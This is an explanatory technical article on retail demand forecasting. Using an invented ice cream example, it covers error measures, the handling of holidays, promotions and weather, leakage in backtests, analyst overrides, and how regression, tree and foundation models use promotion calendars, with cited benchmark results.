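# Retail demand forecasting with holidays, weather and competitor promotions, and the risks of ad hoc analyst judgement

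## What does a retail demand forecast predict, and which outside signals bear on it?

A retail demand forecast estimates how much of each product customers will want to buy over a future period. Retailers start from a product's past sales and add outside signals (also called exogenous signals or covariates), which are any other information that helps predict its demand. The usual ones are holidays, promotions, weather and competitors' offers. A model can learn from these signals as data, or an analyst who reviews the forecast (whose job title may be planner, merchant or forecaster) can use them to change an input or the result by hand.

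What a retail demand forecast predicts depends on the decision it supports. A supermarket ordering one-litre tubs of vanilla ice cream needs a forecast of its own sales of that tub over the next few days. The tub is one SKU, or stock-keeping unit, and the half-litre tub of the same ice cream is another. A head-office planner preparing a summer promotion needs a forecast of the one-litre tub's weekly sales across the whole chain, perhaps months ahead. The store manager draws up the staff rota from the expected number of customers and deliveries, and the ice cream is only a small part of those totals.

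*Retail forecasting*, a review of research and company practice by Fildes, Ma and Kolassa (2018), matches the level of detail in a forecast to the decision it supports. Restocking a store requires daily forecasts for each product, while distribution centres and promotion planning use weekly ones. Choosing which products to stock requires a view of about 12 months. Public test data give an idea of which horizons researchers consider realistic. In the retail tasks in *fev-bench*, a benchmark for forecasting models (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), daily forecasts run from 14 to 61 days ahead and weekly ones from 8 to 52 weeks. The most common horizons are 28 days and 13 weeks.

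Which signals are visible also depends on the level of detail. The summer peak of a slow-selling ice cream flavour may be invisible in its own sales but obvious in total ice cream sales. A promotion on that flavour, however, disappears in the category total. A large chain also has too many products and stores to give each combination much thought. Fildes and colleagues cite a figure of more than a billion such combinations for Walmart.

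### Demand and recorded sales

Demand is what customers would have bought if the product had been on the shelf, but tills record only actual sales. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a store that runs out of strawberries at 11 in the morning and records 100 sales on a day when customers wanted 200. A model trained on the recorded sales will forecast too little, so the store will order too little and run out again.

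Wang and colleagues used data from Dingdong, a Chinese online grocer, on hourly sales and stock status for 863 perishable products at 898 sites between March and June 2024. After restocking at 6 a.m., usually less than 2% of products were out of stock, but by 8 p.m. the share had risen to 26%. They trained a neural network on the raw sales and tested it only on periods without stock-outs, when sales match demand. Its forecasts were 7.37% too low overall and 11.46% too low for fast sellers. They then added estimates of the lost demand to the out-of-stock hours and retrained the network. With the two best estimation methods, the forecasts were 0.57% and 2.58% too high overall. Forecasts for slow sellers barely improved, and one of these two methods made them almost 8% too high.

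In the same data, stock-outs were more common with deeper discounts and with rain. Recorded sales therefore understate a promotion's effect most where it worked best, which makes it harder to estimate uplift, the extra sales that an event causes. Sales of substitutes overstate the usual demand for them, since some customers who find no strawberries buy raspberries. Correcting for these errors takes reliable stock records, but Fildes and colleagues call retailers' system inventories notoriously inaccurate. They also find that much of the research on slow-moving products ignores stock-outs and treats every day without a sale as a day without demand.

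### Scoring a forecast

The table below shows forecasts and sales of the ice cream for one invented week. On Sunday evening, a model forecast demand for the next seven days from past sales and the weather forecast. These are baseline forecasts, meaning that nobody has changed them yet. Here they account for weather but not for promotions or other events. The store never ran out, so sales equal demand.

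| Day | Demand | Forecast | Error | Absolute error | 90% quantile forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 12 | +2 | 2 | 18 |
| Tuesday | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 6 | +4 | 4 | 11 |
| Thursday | 10 | 11 | +1 | 1 | 17 |
| Friday | 15 | 14 | −1 | 1 | 21 |
| Saturday | 30 | 20 | −10 | 10 | 29 |
| Sunday | 25 | 22 | −3 | 3 | 31 |
| Total | 100 | 93 | −7 | 21 | |

The error is forecast minus demand, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen (2023) use this convention in *Demand forecasting for executives and professionals* and warn that many forecasters subtract the forecast from demand instead.

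Bias is the average signed error, here −7/7, or one tub a day too low. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average error ignoring signs, here 21/7, or 3 tubs. A forecast with less bias can have a larger MAE. In an example from the textbook's chapter *Error measures*, demand alternates between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 has no bias and an MAE of 1, while a forecast that follows the alternation but is always half a unit too low has a bias of −0.5 and an MAE of 0.5.

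An MAE of 3 tubs is hard to interpret without knowing how much the product sells. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each day's absolute error by that day's demand and averages the results, which gives about 40% for this week. Most of that comes from Wednesday, when the forecast was off by 4 tubs on a demand of 2, an error of 200%. MAPE is also undefined if any day has no demand. The weighted version (wMAPE) avoids both problems by dividing total absolute error by total demand, which gives 21%.

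A scaled error compares the MAE with how much the series normally moves. The version in fev-bench, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), divides by the average absolute difference between past values one season apart. For daily sales with a weekly pattern,

MASE = MAE / a, where a is the historical average of |demand on day t − demand on day t−7|.

If the ice cream's sales had typically differed by 4 tubs from the same weekday a week earlier, a forecast error of 3 tubs would give a scaled error of 3/4, or 0.75. A value below 1 means that the forecast error was smaller than the typical past error from repeating last week's figure.

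Most of these measures work poorly for slow-selling products. The forecast that minimises the MAE is the median of demand, which is zero for a product that sells on fewer than half of all days. Forecasting zero every day then gets the best score, but a retailer that stocked to that forecast would leave the shelf empty. Slow sellers are not rare. Fildes and colleagues classed 861 of 1,373 household cleaning products at a British retailer as strongly intermittent.

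A stock-out can also make a bad forecast look better than it is. If the store had put out only 24 tubs on Saturday, it would have recorded 24 sales, and six customers would have gone home without ice cream. Measured against recorded sales, the same forecast would have had an MAE of about 2.1 instead of 3, and almost no bias.

Ordering takes more than a central figure, because running out and having tubs left over cost different amounts. A quantile forecast states a level that demand should stay at or below with a given probability. The 90% quantile for Saturday was 29, so the model put the chance of demand above 29 at one in ten. Shchur and colleagues score a quantile forecast Q at level q by the quantile loss,

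2 × max{ q(y − Q), (1 − q)(Q − y) },

where y is the actual demand. At the 90% level, a unit of demand above the quantile costs nine times as much as a unit below it. Saturday's miss by a single tub scores 1.8; Friday's quantile, 6 tubs above demand, scores only 1.2.

A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In the invented week, demand stayed at or below the 90% quantile on six days of seven, or 86%. That is as close to 90% as seven days allow, but seven days are too few to judge calibration. Over a few hundred days, the share should settle near 90%. If it settles near 80%, the model's 90% quantile is too low, and a store that stocks to it will run out about twice as often as planned.

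A store that receives one delivery a week needs the 90% quantile of the week's total, which is usually lower than the sum of the seven daily quantiles. Fildes and colleagues report, from evidence they admit is anecdotal, that most commercial systems calculate such quantiles incorrectly. They also describe a retailer that scored its forecasts one period ahead although its decisions had longer lead times, so it was scoring forecasts that nobody used.

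### What the retailer knows in advance

Outside signals differ in how much a retailer knows about their future values at the forecast origin, the time when it makes the forecast. Fildes and colleagues separate factors the retailer controls, such as its prices and promotions, from those it does not control but whose timing it knows, such as holidays and sporting events. They put weather, the economy and competition in a third group, whose future values also need forecasting. A slightly different division is more useful for the forecaster: signals known in advance, signals that someone can forecast with error, and signals that the retailer sees only late or in part.

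Holidays and the retailer's own promotions are known in advance, but a model has to estimate the size of their effects from past events. Easter's date changes from year to year, so a model cannot treat it as an ordinary seasonal pattern. The effects of promotions are harder to estimate than those of holidays. Promotions combine price cuts, displays, leaflets, apps and loyalty cards, and marketers like novelty, so they regularly promote a product with a combination they have never used for it before.

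Weather forecasts have errors that grow quickly with the horizon. Weather must also improve on a forecast that already uses the sales history, and Kolassa and colleagues make this point about any signal in their chapter *Causal models and predictors*. A correlation with demand is not enough. For example, ice cream sales and temperature rise together every summer, but a model with an ordinary seasonal pattern captures that without temperature data.

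Competitors' promotions fall in the last group. A rival chain does not share its plans, and by the time its leaflet is out the store may already have placed its order. Past records are likely to have gaps, because someone had to notice and log each offer. Many studies of competitive promotions deal with rival brands on the same retailer's shelves, such as Pepsi's offers when forecasting Coca-Cola sales. The retailer runs those promotions itself and knows them in advance, so gains from such data are weak evidence of what it would gain from knowing a rival supermarket's offers.

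A signal can move from one group to another depending on the forecast horizon. Kolassa and colleagues note that if a company fixes its advertising budget one month ahead, the budget helps only with forecasts up to one month ahead. Similarly, a promotion calendar that covers six weeks helps with only the first six weeks of a thirteen-week forecast.

Forecasting software usually offers fewer categories. The benchmark fev-bench has static covariates, such as a store's location, and two kinds that change over time. "Known" covariates have values for the whole forecast period, while "past-only" covariates have values only up to the forecast origin. In its version of the data from the M5 competition, a standard retail test with 30,490 series, all eight changing covariates count as known. Weather fits neither changing category well, but the benchmark's electricity-demand tasks list weather series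 as known, for horizons of up to 168 hours.

### Conditional and genuine forecasts

That labelling matters because most evidence on outside signals comes from tests on past data, where the following week's weather is already recorded. The textbook section *Forecasting with regression* distinguishes genuine, or ex-ante, forecasts, which use only information available when the forecast is made, from ex-post forecasts, which are conditional on the values the signals later took.

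In the ice cream example, suppose that on Sunday evening the weather service expected a mild Saturday, and the model forecast sales of 20 tubs for that day. Saturday turned out hot. A researcher who reruns the model a year later with the recorded temperature gets a forecast of 28 tubs, and the MAE for the week falls from 3 to about 1.9. The researcher reports a 38% improvement, but the store could not have achieved it because no one knew Saturday's actual temperature on Sunday.

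A little algebra shows where the overstatement is worst. Let demand be a + b × temperature + e, where e is everything the model cannot explain, with variance σ². Let the temperature forecast miss with variance τ². If the two kinds of error are unrelated and the model has b right, then

- with the actual temperature, the error variance is σ²;
- with the forecast temperature, it is σ² + b²τ².

The gap grows with the square of b, so a test with actual weather is most misleading for the products that respond most strongly to weather. These are the products for which a retailer would consider buying weather data.

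For this reason, Kolassa and colleagues advise forecasters to assess a weather-based model using predicted weather. A test of three-day-ahead sales forecasts needs the weather forecasts that were available three days ahead, and Fildes and colleagues found archives of these much more expensive than records of actual weather. That expense probably explains much of the conditional testing in the literature. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume that promotions, weather and the calendar are all known seven days ahead, which is fair for the calendar and reasonable for planned promotions but optimistic for weather.

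Prices and budgets can also leak future information into a forecast, even though the retailer sets them. *Scalable estimation of VARMA models* (Paulin and Elvira, 2026) tests its method on retail data by forecasting units sold given the observed price path. If a store planned those prices beforehand, the test comes close to a real forecast. If it cut a price midway because sales were slow, the observed price reflects information about demand that did not exist at the forecast origin. An advertising example in the Kolassa textbook may have the same problem. A regression on the same month's advertising spending had an MAE of 1,954, against 4,810 for a method that used only past sales. According to the book, higher sales may increase the advertising budget. To the extent that this happened within the month, part of the regression's advantage came from information that was not available in advance.

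The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes the general fault as confusing a model's capability with the availability of information. It recommends reconstructing the data as they stood at each decision, using the original values of any figures later revised. Researchers normally combine this with a rolling origin, in which they make a forecast with data up to one date, score it, move the date forward and repeat.

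A promotion planner can use a conditional forecast to estimate how many tubs would sell at 20% off, but the accuracy of that forecast does not measure how well the retailer can predict next week's sales.

### Where an analyst can intervene

An analyst can step in at four points between the raw data and the delivery of goods, the first of which is the choice of signals. Fildes and colleagues describe a "barbecue predictor", which is true whenever the temperature exceeds, say, 20 degrees Celsius and clouds cover less than 20% of the sky. An analyst has to think of this predictor, set its thresholds and decide which products' forecasts should use it.

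The analyst can also supply a signal's values or its expected effect, for instance by entering next month's promotion and stating that it will double sales. Many retailers do this by multiplying a baseline forecast that excludes promotions by an uplift, often estimated from the most recent similar promotion and a manager's opinion.

An analyst can also change the forecast itself. For example, the analyst may know that the school next to the supermarket is holding its summer fair on Saturday, and raise the forecast from 20 tubs to 27. Relevant information that the analyst has but that is not in the model is called private information. Manual changes to a forecast or to one of its inputs are called judgemental adjustments, or overrides. An override of the central forecast leaves the 90% quantile at 29 unless someone changes that too.

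Finally, the analyst can leave the forecast alone and change the order. Ordering 35 tubs against a forecast of 20 may be sensible if an empty freezer on a hot Saturday costs more than a few leftover tubs. The larger order reflects those costs, and the demand forecast is still 20. In practice, people mix up forecasts and orders. Fildes and colleagues discuss a non-food retail chain whose staff adjusted about 20% of its forecasts. The official aim was accuracy, but the review suggests that many of the changes had more to do with stock and service levels. Anyone who later scores such a forecast for accuracy is actually scoring an order quantity.

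Judging an intervention requires keeping the forecasts from before and after it. Forecast value added (FVA) is the change in error or bias between the two. Raising Saturday's forecast to 27 tubs cuts that day's absolute error from 10 to 3 and the week's MAE from 3 to 2. Adding the same seven tubs to Tuesday's forecast, which was exactly right, would raise the MAE to 4.

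## How do holidays and promotions enter a forecasting model?

Many retailers use the simplest way to include a promotion, which is to multiply a baseline forecast without events by an uplift. In its basic form, this base-lift method uses the average uplift of similar past events. Suppose the supermarket normally sells 100 one-litre tubs of vanilla ice cream a week, and sold 1.8, 2.4 and 3 times that amount in its last three promotions. The average uplift is 2.4, so the forecast for the next promotion is 240 tubs.

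The difficulty starts with the 100. Nobody observes normal sales during a promotion, and Abolghasemi, Gerlach and colleagues (2019), in *Demand forecasting in supply chain*, point out that this leaves no true figure to check a baseline against. A retailer can also spoil the baseline by leaving promoted weeks in the sales history. Exponential smoothing, a common method, moves the forecast a fixed share of the way towards the latest sales. If that share is 30%, one promoted week of 240 tubs raises the baseline from 100 to 142. The store then orders too much for the next ordinary week. If another promotion follows instead, the forecast becomes 142 × 2.4, or 341 tubs, which counts part of the uplift twice. (Analysts who enter events by hand can make the same mistake.)

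The other difficulty is deciding which past promotions are similar. Fildes and colleagues describe a 1993 system that picks the past promotions closest to the planned one, adjusts their sales for any differences and combines the results into one projection. They suspect retailers stay with base-lift because their software already works that way, not because anyone has compared it with more complex methods.

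Base-lift has no good way to forecast a promotion that combines features in a new way, such as a deeper price cut without a display. Abolghasemi and colleagues make the uplift depend on price. They forecast the baseline with a standard time-series model, subtract it from total demand to get the uplift, and regress the uplift on price for each range of promotional prices. In 843 demand series from a consumer goods company, price had an average correlation of −0.83 with total demand and −0.89 with the uplift. Price was the only external variable they had, so the estimated price effect includes any effect of displays or advertising that accompanied the price cuts.

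### A regression on price, display, feature and holidays

If past promotions combined price cuts, displays and advertising in different ways, a regression can estimate a separate effect for each. The usual retail version works in logarithms. The best-known example is SCAN*PRO, a model from 1988 for supermarket scanner data. In simplified form,

log(sales) = log(normal sales) + b₁ log(price / regular price) + b₂ display + b₃ feature + b₄ holiday + error.

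"Display" equals 1 in a week when the store has a special display for the product and 0 otherwise. "Feature" works the same way for an advertisement in the leaflet, and "holiday" for a holiday week. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so each term multiplies normal sales by some factor. The coefficients below are invented, and the planned promotion is a 20% price cut with a display.

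| Term | Value next week | Coefficient | Factor next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of price / regular price | log 0.8 = −0.223 | −2.5 | 1.75 |
| Display | 1 | 0.262 | 1.30 |
| Feature | 0 | 0.336 | 1 |
| Holiday | 0 | 0.182 | 1 |

The price coefficient is the price elasticity, the percentage change in sales for a 1% change in price. At −2.5, a 1% cut raises sales by about 2.5%. A 20% cut raises them by more than 20 × 2.5%, since the effect compounds: 0.8 to the power −2.5 is 1.75, an increase of 75%. For the other terms, the factor is the exponential of the coefficient. A display multiplies sales by e^0.262, or 1.3, a leaflet advertisement would multiply them by 1.4, and a holiday week by 1.2. The forecast is therefore

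100 × 0.8^(−2.5) × 1.3 ≈ 227 tubs.

Multiplying the two effects assumes that the display sells an extra 52 tubs during the price cut (from 175 to 227) but only 30 at the regular price. A modeller who doubts this can add an interaction term, an extra coefficient that applies only when the display and the price cut occur together. Some offers also need their own indicator. A buy-one-get-one-free offer and a half-price offer can have the same unit price, but Fildes and colleagues note that their effects differ.

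Zero has no logarithm, so a regression on log sales cannot use a week with no sales. For slow sellers, Fildes and colleagues mention Poisson and negative binomial regression as alternatives. Both model counts directly, including zeros.

### Why the average is higher than 227

The regression's errors are symmetric in logarithms but not in tubs. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4. An error of +0.4 turns 227 tubs into 339, which is 112 more, while an error of −0.4 turns it into 152, which is only 75 fewer. Demand is equally likely to fall above or below 227, so 227 is the median. The large misses above it pull the mean higher:

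mean = 227 × e^(0.4²/2) = 227 × 1.083 ≈ 246 tubs.

Which figure to use depends on the purpose. The median minimises the MAE for one store, but the sum of many stores' medians can fall short of their total demand. A buyer who adds the medians for 100 such stores orders 22,700 tubs, while expected demand is about 24,600. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, similarly found that median forecasts from TimesFM, a pretrained model, fell well below the actual totals for Walmart products, so they used its mean forecasts.

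Quantiles, unlike means, need no correction. The 90% quantile of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations above the centre, so the 90% quantile of demand is 227 × e^(1.28 × 0.4), or about 379 tubs.

### Holidays that move, and the days around them

Some holidays, such as Christmas, need no indicator of their own because they fall on the same date each year, and a model with a yearly seasonal pattern will learn their effect. Easter can fall anywhere from 22 March to 25 April. In 2025 it ended week 16 of the year, and in 2026 it ended week 14, so a purely seasonal model trained on 2025 forecasts the 2026 Easter peak two weeks late. An indicator that marks the actual date of Easter each year corrects this timing error.

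Spring Festival, the Chinese New Year holiday, starts between 21 January and 20 February, and a similar indicator works for it. Ramadan is harder to model because it lasts a month and starts about 11 days earlier each year, taking around 33 years to pass through all the seasons. A retailer with three years of data has seen it at only one time of year and cannot easily separate its effect from the season's. Shopping also changes during the month, so a single indicator is too coarse. A better input is the number of days since Ramadan began, or separate indicators for the days before it, each week within it and the festival at its end. Where its start depends on sighting the new moon, the date is also uncertain by a day.

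Paydays matter too. Iyer and Dabbeeru's plan data include Ecuadorian paydays, which fall on the 15th and the last day of the month, and the days when American states pay out food assistance.

Customers often shop before a holiday and stay at home on the day. *EventCast* (2026), a study of online retail, reports a surge in sales before religious and cultural holidays and a drop during them. A single indicator for the whole period averages the two effects. Suppose a store normally sells 10 cakes a day, but sells 16 on each of the two days before a holiday and 4 on the holiday itself. A model with one indicator for all three days would forecast 12 cakes for each, which is 4 too few on the days before the holiday and 8 too many on the holiday. Forecasters usually fix this by giving each day around the holiday its own coefficient, but they then have to estimate more coefficients from the same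 few holidays.

### Events that overlap

In the EventCast data, about 38% of event days had two or more events, most often a free-shipping campaign and incentives for sellers. A log-linear model multiplies the effects of overlapping events. If a holiday and a promotion would each double sales, it forecasts four times normal sales when they coincide, which may be far too high if the same customers respond to both.

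*Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (Feddersen and Cleophas, 2024) describes a model in which the user puts the influences on demand in order, for example weekday, promotion, holiday. The weekday effect does not depend on the other two. The promotion effect can vary by weekday, and the holiday effect can depend on both the weekday and any promotion. A neural network estimates these effects, and the forecast is their sum plus the general level of sales. An analyst can see how many units the model attributes to each influence, although the split depends on the order the user chose.

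Promotions on different products overlap as well. If the supermarket promotes vanilla and chocolate ice cream in the same week, each takes sales from the other, so separate forecasts will add up to too much. Iyer and Dabbeeru correct this in one of their models by estimating α, the fraction of the summed uplifts that remains for the category as a whole. They then scale all the forecasts in the category by the same factor to match the reduced total.

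Suppose three flavours normally sell 100 tubs each, two go on promotion, and separate forecasts give 227 tubs for each of those two. With 100 for the third, the forecasts add up to 554, of which 254 is uplift. If α is 0.4, the category total should be 300 + 0.4 × 254, or about 402. Scaling each forecast by 402/554 gives 165 tubs for each promoted flavour and 72 for the third, which loses customers to the others. Iyer and Dabbeeru warn that α does not measure where promoted sales come from, because retailers do not choose their promotions at random.

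### The dip after a promotion

When ice cream is 20% off, some customers buy next week's tub early, and sales then fall below normal until they run out. Fildes and colleagues report larger uplifts and deeper dips afterwards for products that keep well than for fresh ones. Iyer and Dabbeeru review a study that found switching from other brands explained only about a third of the extra units sold, and another that found substitution within the category mattered more than stockpiling for perishable supermarket products.

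A regression can include the dip through an indicator for the week or two after a promotion. If sales run 15% below normal in each of those weeks, the coefficient is log 0.85, or −0.163. The promotion calendar gives the indicator's future values. Plain base-lift leaves the dip out, so the store orders 100 tubs a week and sells 85. With the 30% smoothing from before, two such weeks also lower the baseline to 92, and a later promotion that sells 227 tubs then appears to have an uplift of 2.46 instead of 2.27.

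The dip in sales after a promotion is often hard to find in the data. *Contextual Deconvolution for Variance-Stable Demand Sensing* (2026) cites earlier work on the "post-promotion dip puzzle", in which other changes over time hide the dip in aggregate sales. Shoppers also stock up for different lengths of time, some for one week and others for five, which makes the dip shallower and longer. So flat sales after a promotion are weak evidence that nobody stocked up, and an estimated dip of zero may only mean that the data are too noisy to show one.

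### Too few events for one product

Two years of weekly data contain only two Easters and perhaps four promotions of a given tub. If each promotion's log uplift varies around its true value with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of four has a standard error of 0.4/√4, or 0.2. With an estimated uplift of 2.27, the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 3.4. Splitting those four promotions into price, display and feature effects makes each estimate even less certain.

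Pooling means estimating effects from many products or stores together. If 400 promotions had the same true uplift and unrelated errors, the standard error would fall to 0.02. The real gain is smaller because promotions in the same week share weather and shoppers. The usual compromise, according to Fildes and colleagues, is to estimate a separate baseline for each store but use the same price effects and seasonal patterns for all of them. PromoCast, a promotion forecasting model from 1999, used a pooled regression with 67 variables. Later researchers looked for patterns in its remaining errors by manufacturer and type of merchandise, and turned those patterns into correction rules.

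If the products are not alike, pooling gives a precise but wrong estimate of the effect for each one. The studies in the Fildes review disagree on how serious this is. One found that letting effects differ between stores hardly improved forecasts. Another found a considerable gain, but only when the model also allowed flexible response curves. Nobody has worked out systematically how much history a product needs before its own model beats a pooled one, and deciding what to pool is still a matter of judgement.

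Shrinkage avoids an all-or-nothing choice by combining a product's own estimate with the group average. In a simple version, the weight on the product's own estimate is

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n),

where n is its number of past promotions, σ is the noise in a single promotion's log uplift and τ is how much true log uplifts differ between products. Suppose the tub's own promotions suggest an uplift of 3 and the ice cream category averages 2, with σ = 0.4 and τ = 0.2. After one promotion, the weight is 0.2 and the combined uplift is 2.17. After four it is 0.5 and the uplift is 2.45, and after 36 it is 0.9 and the uplift is 2.88. The tub's own record counts for more as evidence accumulates.

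The LASSO instead uses shrinkage to narrow down a large number of possible causes. A category may contain hundreds of products whose promotions could affect the tub's sales. The LASSO penalises the size of the coefficients, which pulls them all towards zero and sets many to exactly zero. Fildes and colleagues describe several retail models that use it to choose which rival products' promotions to keep. Contextual Deconvolution combines similar penalties with pooling across a product hierarchy, to make the old split into baseline and uplift practical for tens of thousands of SKUs.

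### Global trees and neural networks

A global model is a single model trained on the pooled data of many products or stores. Gradient-boosted trees are the most established kind. The training data form a table with one row for each product, store and day. The model builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree might split the rows by whether the product is on promotion, then by whether its price is below 85% of the regular price, to form groups with similar sales.

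The row for next Saturday contains that day's planned price, promotion and holiday indicators, which need no special treatment. Past sales require more care. For forecasts up to 28 days ahead, Iyer and Dabbeeru give their trees (built with LightGBM, a widely used program) only sales from at least 28 days before the day being forecast, because later figures would not exist yet for the last day of the forecast. The other inputs are rolling averages of sales, the price relative to its recent high, the calendar and a product label. Where a data set has no record of displays, the researchers enter the value as unknown, since a zero would mean that there was no display.

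Trees can capture interactions that the modeller hasn't specified, but they do not extrapolate. If the deepest discount in the data is 40%, a tree groups a 50% discount with it and forecasts the same sales. The log-linear regression would forecast higher sales, but there is no data to confirm that its curve holds beyond 40%.

Neural networks usually take past and future inputs separately. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, for example, takes past sales, prices and promotions as one input and the planned prices and promotions for each future day as another. Iyer and Dabbeeru built a network that keeps the base-lift idea. It summarises a product's recent history as a set of numbers, its "state", and updates that state one period at a time under the promotion plan. The network calculates a baseline as if nothing were planned, so changing the plan doesn't affect it. It then multiplies the baseline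 by an uplift, which is exactly 1 when nothing is planned, to get the forecast. Because the state carries over between periods, a promotion this week can also lower next week's forecast.

### Taking events out and putting them back

Several systems from 2026 separate event effects from ordinary sales and learn both from data. *Lift Out, Kick In* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Loki, which divides past sales by the estimated effects of past events, extends the cleaned series with an ordinary forecasting model, and multiplies that forecast by the estimated effects of future events. For example, if a bank holiday is estimated to raise ice cream sales by half, Loki adjusts last year's holiday sales from 150 tubs to 100. If the model then forecasts 100 tubs for this year's holiday week, Loki raises the forecast to 150.

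Loki uses the same estimated response to divide event effects out of past sales and to multiply them into the forecast, and it trains all its parts together on the final forecast error. A bad estimate of a past event therefore harms the forecast twice, which gives the system more to learn from in training. The response can start before an event and fade after it, and Loki combines overlapping events by adding the logarithms of their effects. Prices go into the ordinary forecasting model instead. Loki removes a promotion's effect from past sales only if the event schedule lists the promotion.

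To test Loki's estimates, Zhu and colleagues added artificial events with known effects to ride-hailing data and Walmart sales data. When the effects were multiplicative, Loki removed more than 93% of the distortion from past data and recovered future effects about as well. When the effects in the ride-hailing data were additive, Loki's error in estimating future effects was four times that of an additive version. When the artificial events had no effect, Loki estimated almost no effect.

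Loki also had a lower average absolute error than 18 other methods on real data, but part of the gain has little to do with events. On the ride-hailing data, its error was 7.9% lower than that of a version without the final multiplication when both the past and future periods contained events, and still 4.8% lower when neither did. Zhu and colleagues warn against reading the estimated effects as causal.

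As Zhu and colleagues describe it, *CEDAR* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first makes a forecast that already reflects the planned actions, then corrects its remaining errors using event information. EventCast uses a language model to turn knowledge about events into inputs. It produces one forecast from past sales and another from future events, then takes a weighted average of the two. The event part of that average is easy to inspect, but it is not an uplift added to a baseline, as in a base-lift model, because the weights apply to both parts.

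### Foundation models

A time-series foundation model is pretrained on many time series and can forecast a new one without further training. Most early models took only past sales as input, so they could not use a promotion calendar. There are now two ways to include one.

The older method applies a linear model before the foundation model. Iyer and Dabbeeru describe how this works with TimesFM 2.5, a Google model. The linear model estimates the effects of price, promotions and holidays across groups of 2,048 series. TimesFM then forecasts whatever the linear model has not explained, and the final forecast is the sum of the two. This method works with any foundation model, and the coefficients are easy to read. But a linear model misses interactions unless someone adds them. It also gives each planned event a single effect. If the retailer adds that effect to every quantile, a promotion moves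 the whole range up without widening it, although sales are usually less predictable during promotions.

In the newer approach, the forecasting model reads these inputs directly. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025), which describes an Amazon model, treats past sales, prices and promotion indicators as parallel series. The price and promotion series continue through the forecast period, while future sales are left blank, and an extra indicator marks which values are real. The model cuts each series into blocks of consecutive time steps, then applies attention, a calculation that sets how much weight each block gives to the others. It alternates between linking blocks of the same series across time and linking different series at the same time, which lets it match past sales peaks to past promotions. It uses that pattern to infer the effect of the next promotion and returns 21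 quantiles for each day. Forecasters can also group related products, which helps when some have short histories.

In October 2026 the French company Mistral released a family of such models in four sizes, which Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) describes as efficient enough for ordinary processors. Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026), in *Timestral*, let the model use the promotion calendar when it processes sales, but not sales when it processes the calendar. During training, the model receives whole series, including the part it has to forecast. When it processes the calendar for a given date, it can use later dates, so if it could also use sales at that step, future sales could leak into the forecast.

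Timestral also leaves holiday indicators at 0 and 1 while it rescales other inputs. Ordinary rescaling would make an indicator's value depend on how rare the event is. The value would be about 19 for a holiday on two days out of 730, but 3 for a promotion on 73 of them. Timestral receives no dates, and Chronos-2 receives only the position of each time step. A retailer that wants either model to account for Easter therefore has to supply an indicator that marks both past and future Easters.

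Google has since moved to the same approach. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) attaches future blocks of the promotion calendar to the current block, so that the model can use upcoming promotions. In its example, ice cream sales are about 20% higher on promotion days. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) also alternates attention across time and across series, and reports better forecasts when the model is given future inputs.

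A model can accept a promotion indicator as an input and still forecast the promotion's effect badly. Potapczynski, Selvam and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN-TS, which adapts a model for ordinary data tables and largely ignores the order of the rows, in *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*. They built an artificial series in which sales rose before each promotion, peaked during it and then fell below normal. Given a 0/1 promotion indicator, TabPFN-TS forecast only a smaller peak. Their own model, which takes order into account, reproduced the full pattern. A retailer using a model that ignores order would have to supply the days before and after each promotion as separate inputs, as in a regression.

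Chronos-2 has a different weakness. In tests in *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026), it failed to use a second series that ran ahead of the one it had to forecast, even though the second series' past values already contained the answer. Its forecasts were almost perfect in another test, where the second series was identical to the first and included the future values. A retailer might have a series that runs ahead if, say, searches on its website rise a week before sales do. If the retailer knows the lead time, it can shift the searches forward by seven days and enter them as a known future input, at least for the first week of the forecast.

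## How much do holiday, promotion and competitor data improve forecasts?

The fairest way to measure a signal's value is to run the same model on the same data with and without it. In such tests, adding data on a retailer's own prices and promotions cut forecast errors by 10 to 30% at two chains that ran regular deals, but did not improve forecasts at Walmart. Holiday data changed the average error very little. Most of the evidence on competitors concerns rival brands in the same shop, whose promotions help predict a product's sales. There is much less evidence on rival shops.

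### One model, with and without the plan

Iyer and Dabbeeru tested the pretrained model TimesFM on nine public data sets from four retailers. They compared forecasts based on past sales alone with forecasts that also used the plan, meaning each period's price and whatever promotions, holidays and paydays the data set records. Six of the data sets are product categories from Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain, in the 1990s. The other three are Walmart's M5 data, data from the Ecuadorian grocer Favorita, and *Breakfast at the Frat*, which covers 55 products in 77 stores. Forecasts ran eight weeks ahead on the weekly data and 28 days ahead on the daily data.

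Their error measure resembles the MASE but squares the errors, so large misses count for more. It scales each series' error by its past period-to-period changes, then weights the series by revenue (by units for Favorita). The figures below are averages of this error over all levels, from one product in one store to the chain total.

| Data set | Without the plan | With the plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
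| Breakfast at the Frat | 0.691 | 0.482 | −30% |
| Dominick's snack crackers | 1.079 | 0.855 | −21% |
| Dominick's cheese | 0.727 | 0.612 | −16% |
| Dominick's soft drinks | 0.909 | 0.770 | −15% |
| Dominick's bottled juice | 0.791 | 0.673 | −15% |
| Dominick's analgesics | 0.804 | 0.723 | −10% |
| Dominick's frozen entrees | 0.529 | 0.476 | −10% |
| Favorita | 0.518 | 0.501 | −3% |
| M5 (Walmart) | 0.964 | 0.982 | +2% |

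Categories with more promotion do not always gain more. Dominick's sold 45% of its frozen entrees on deal and 14% of its analgesics, but the plan cut the error by 10% in both categories.

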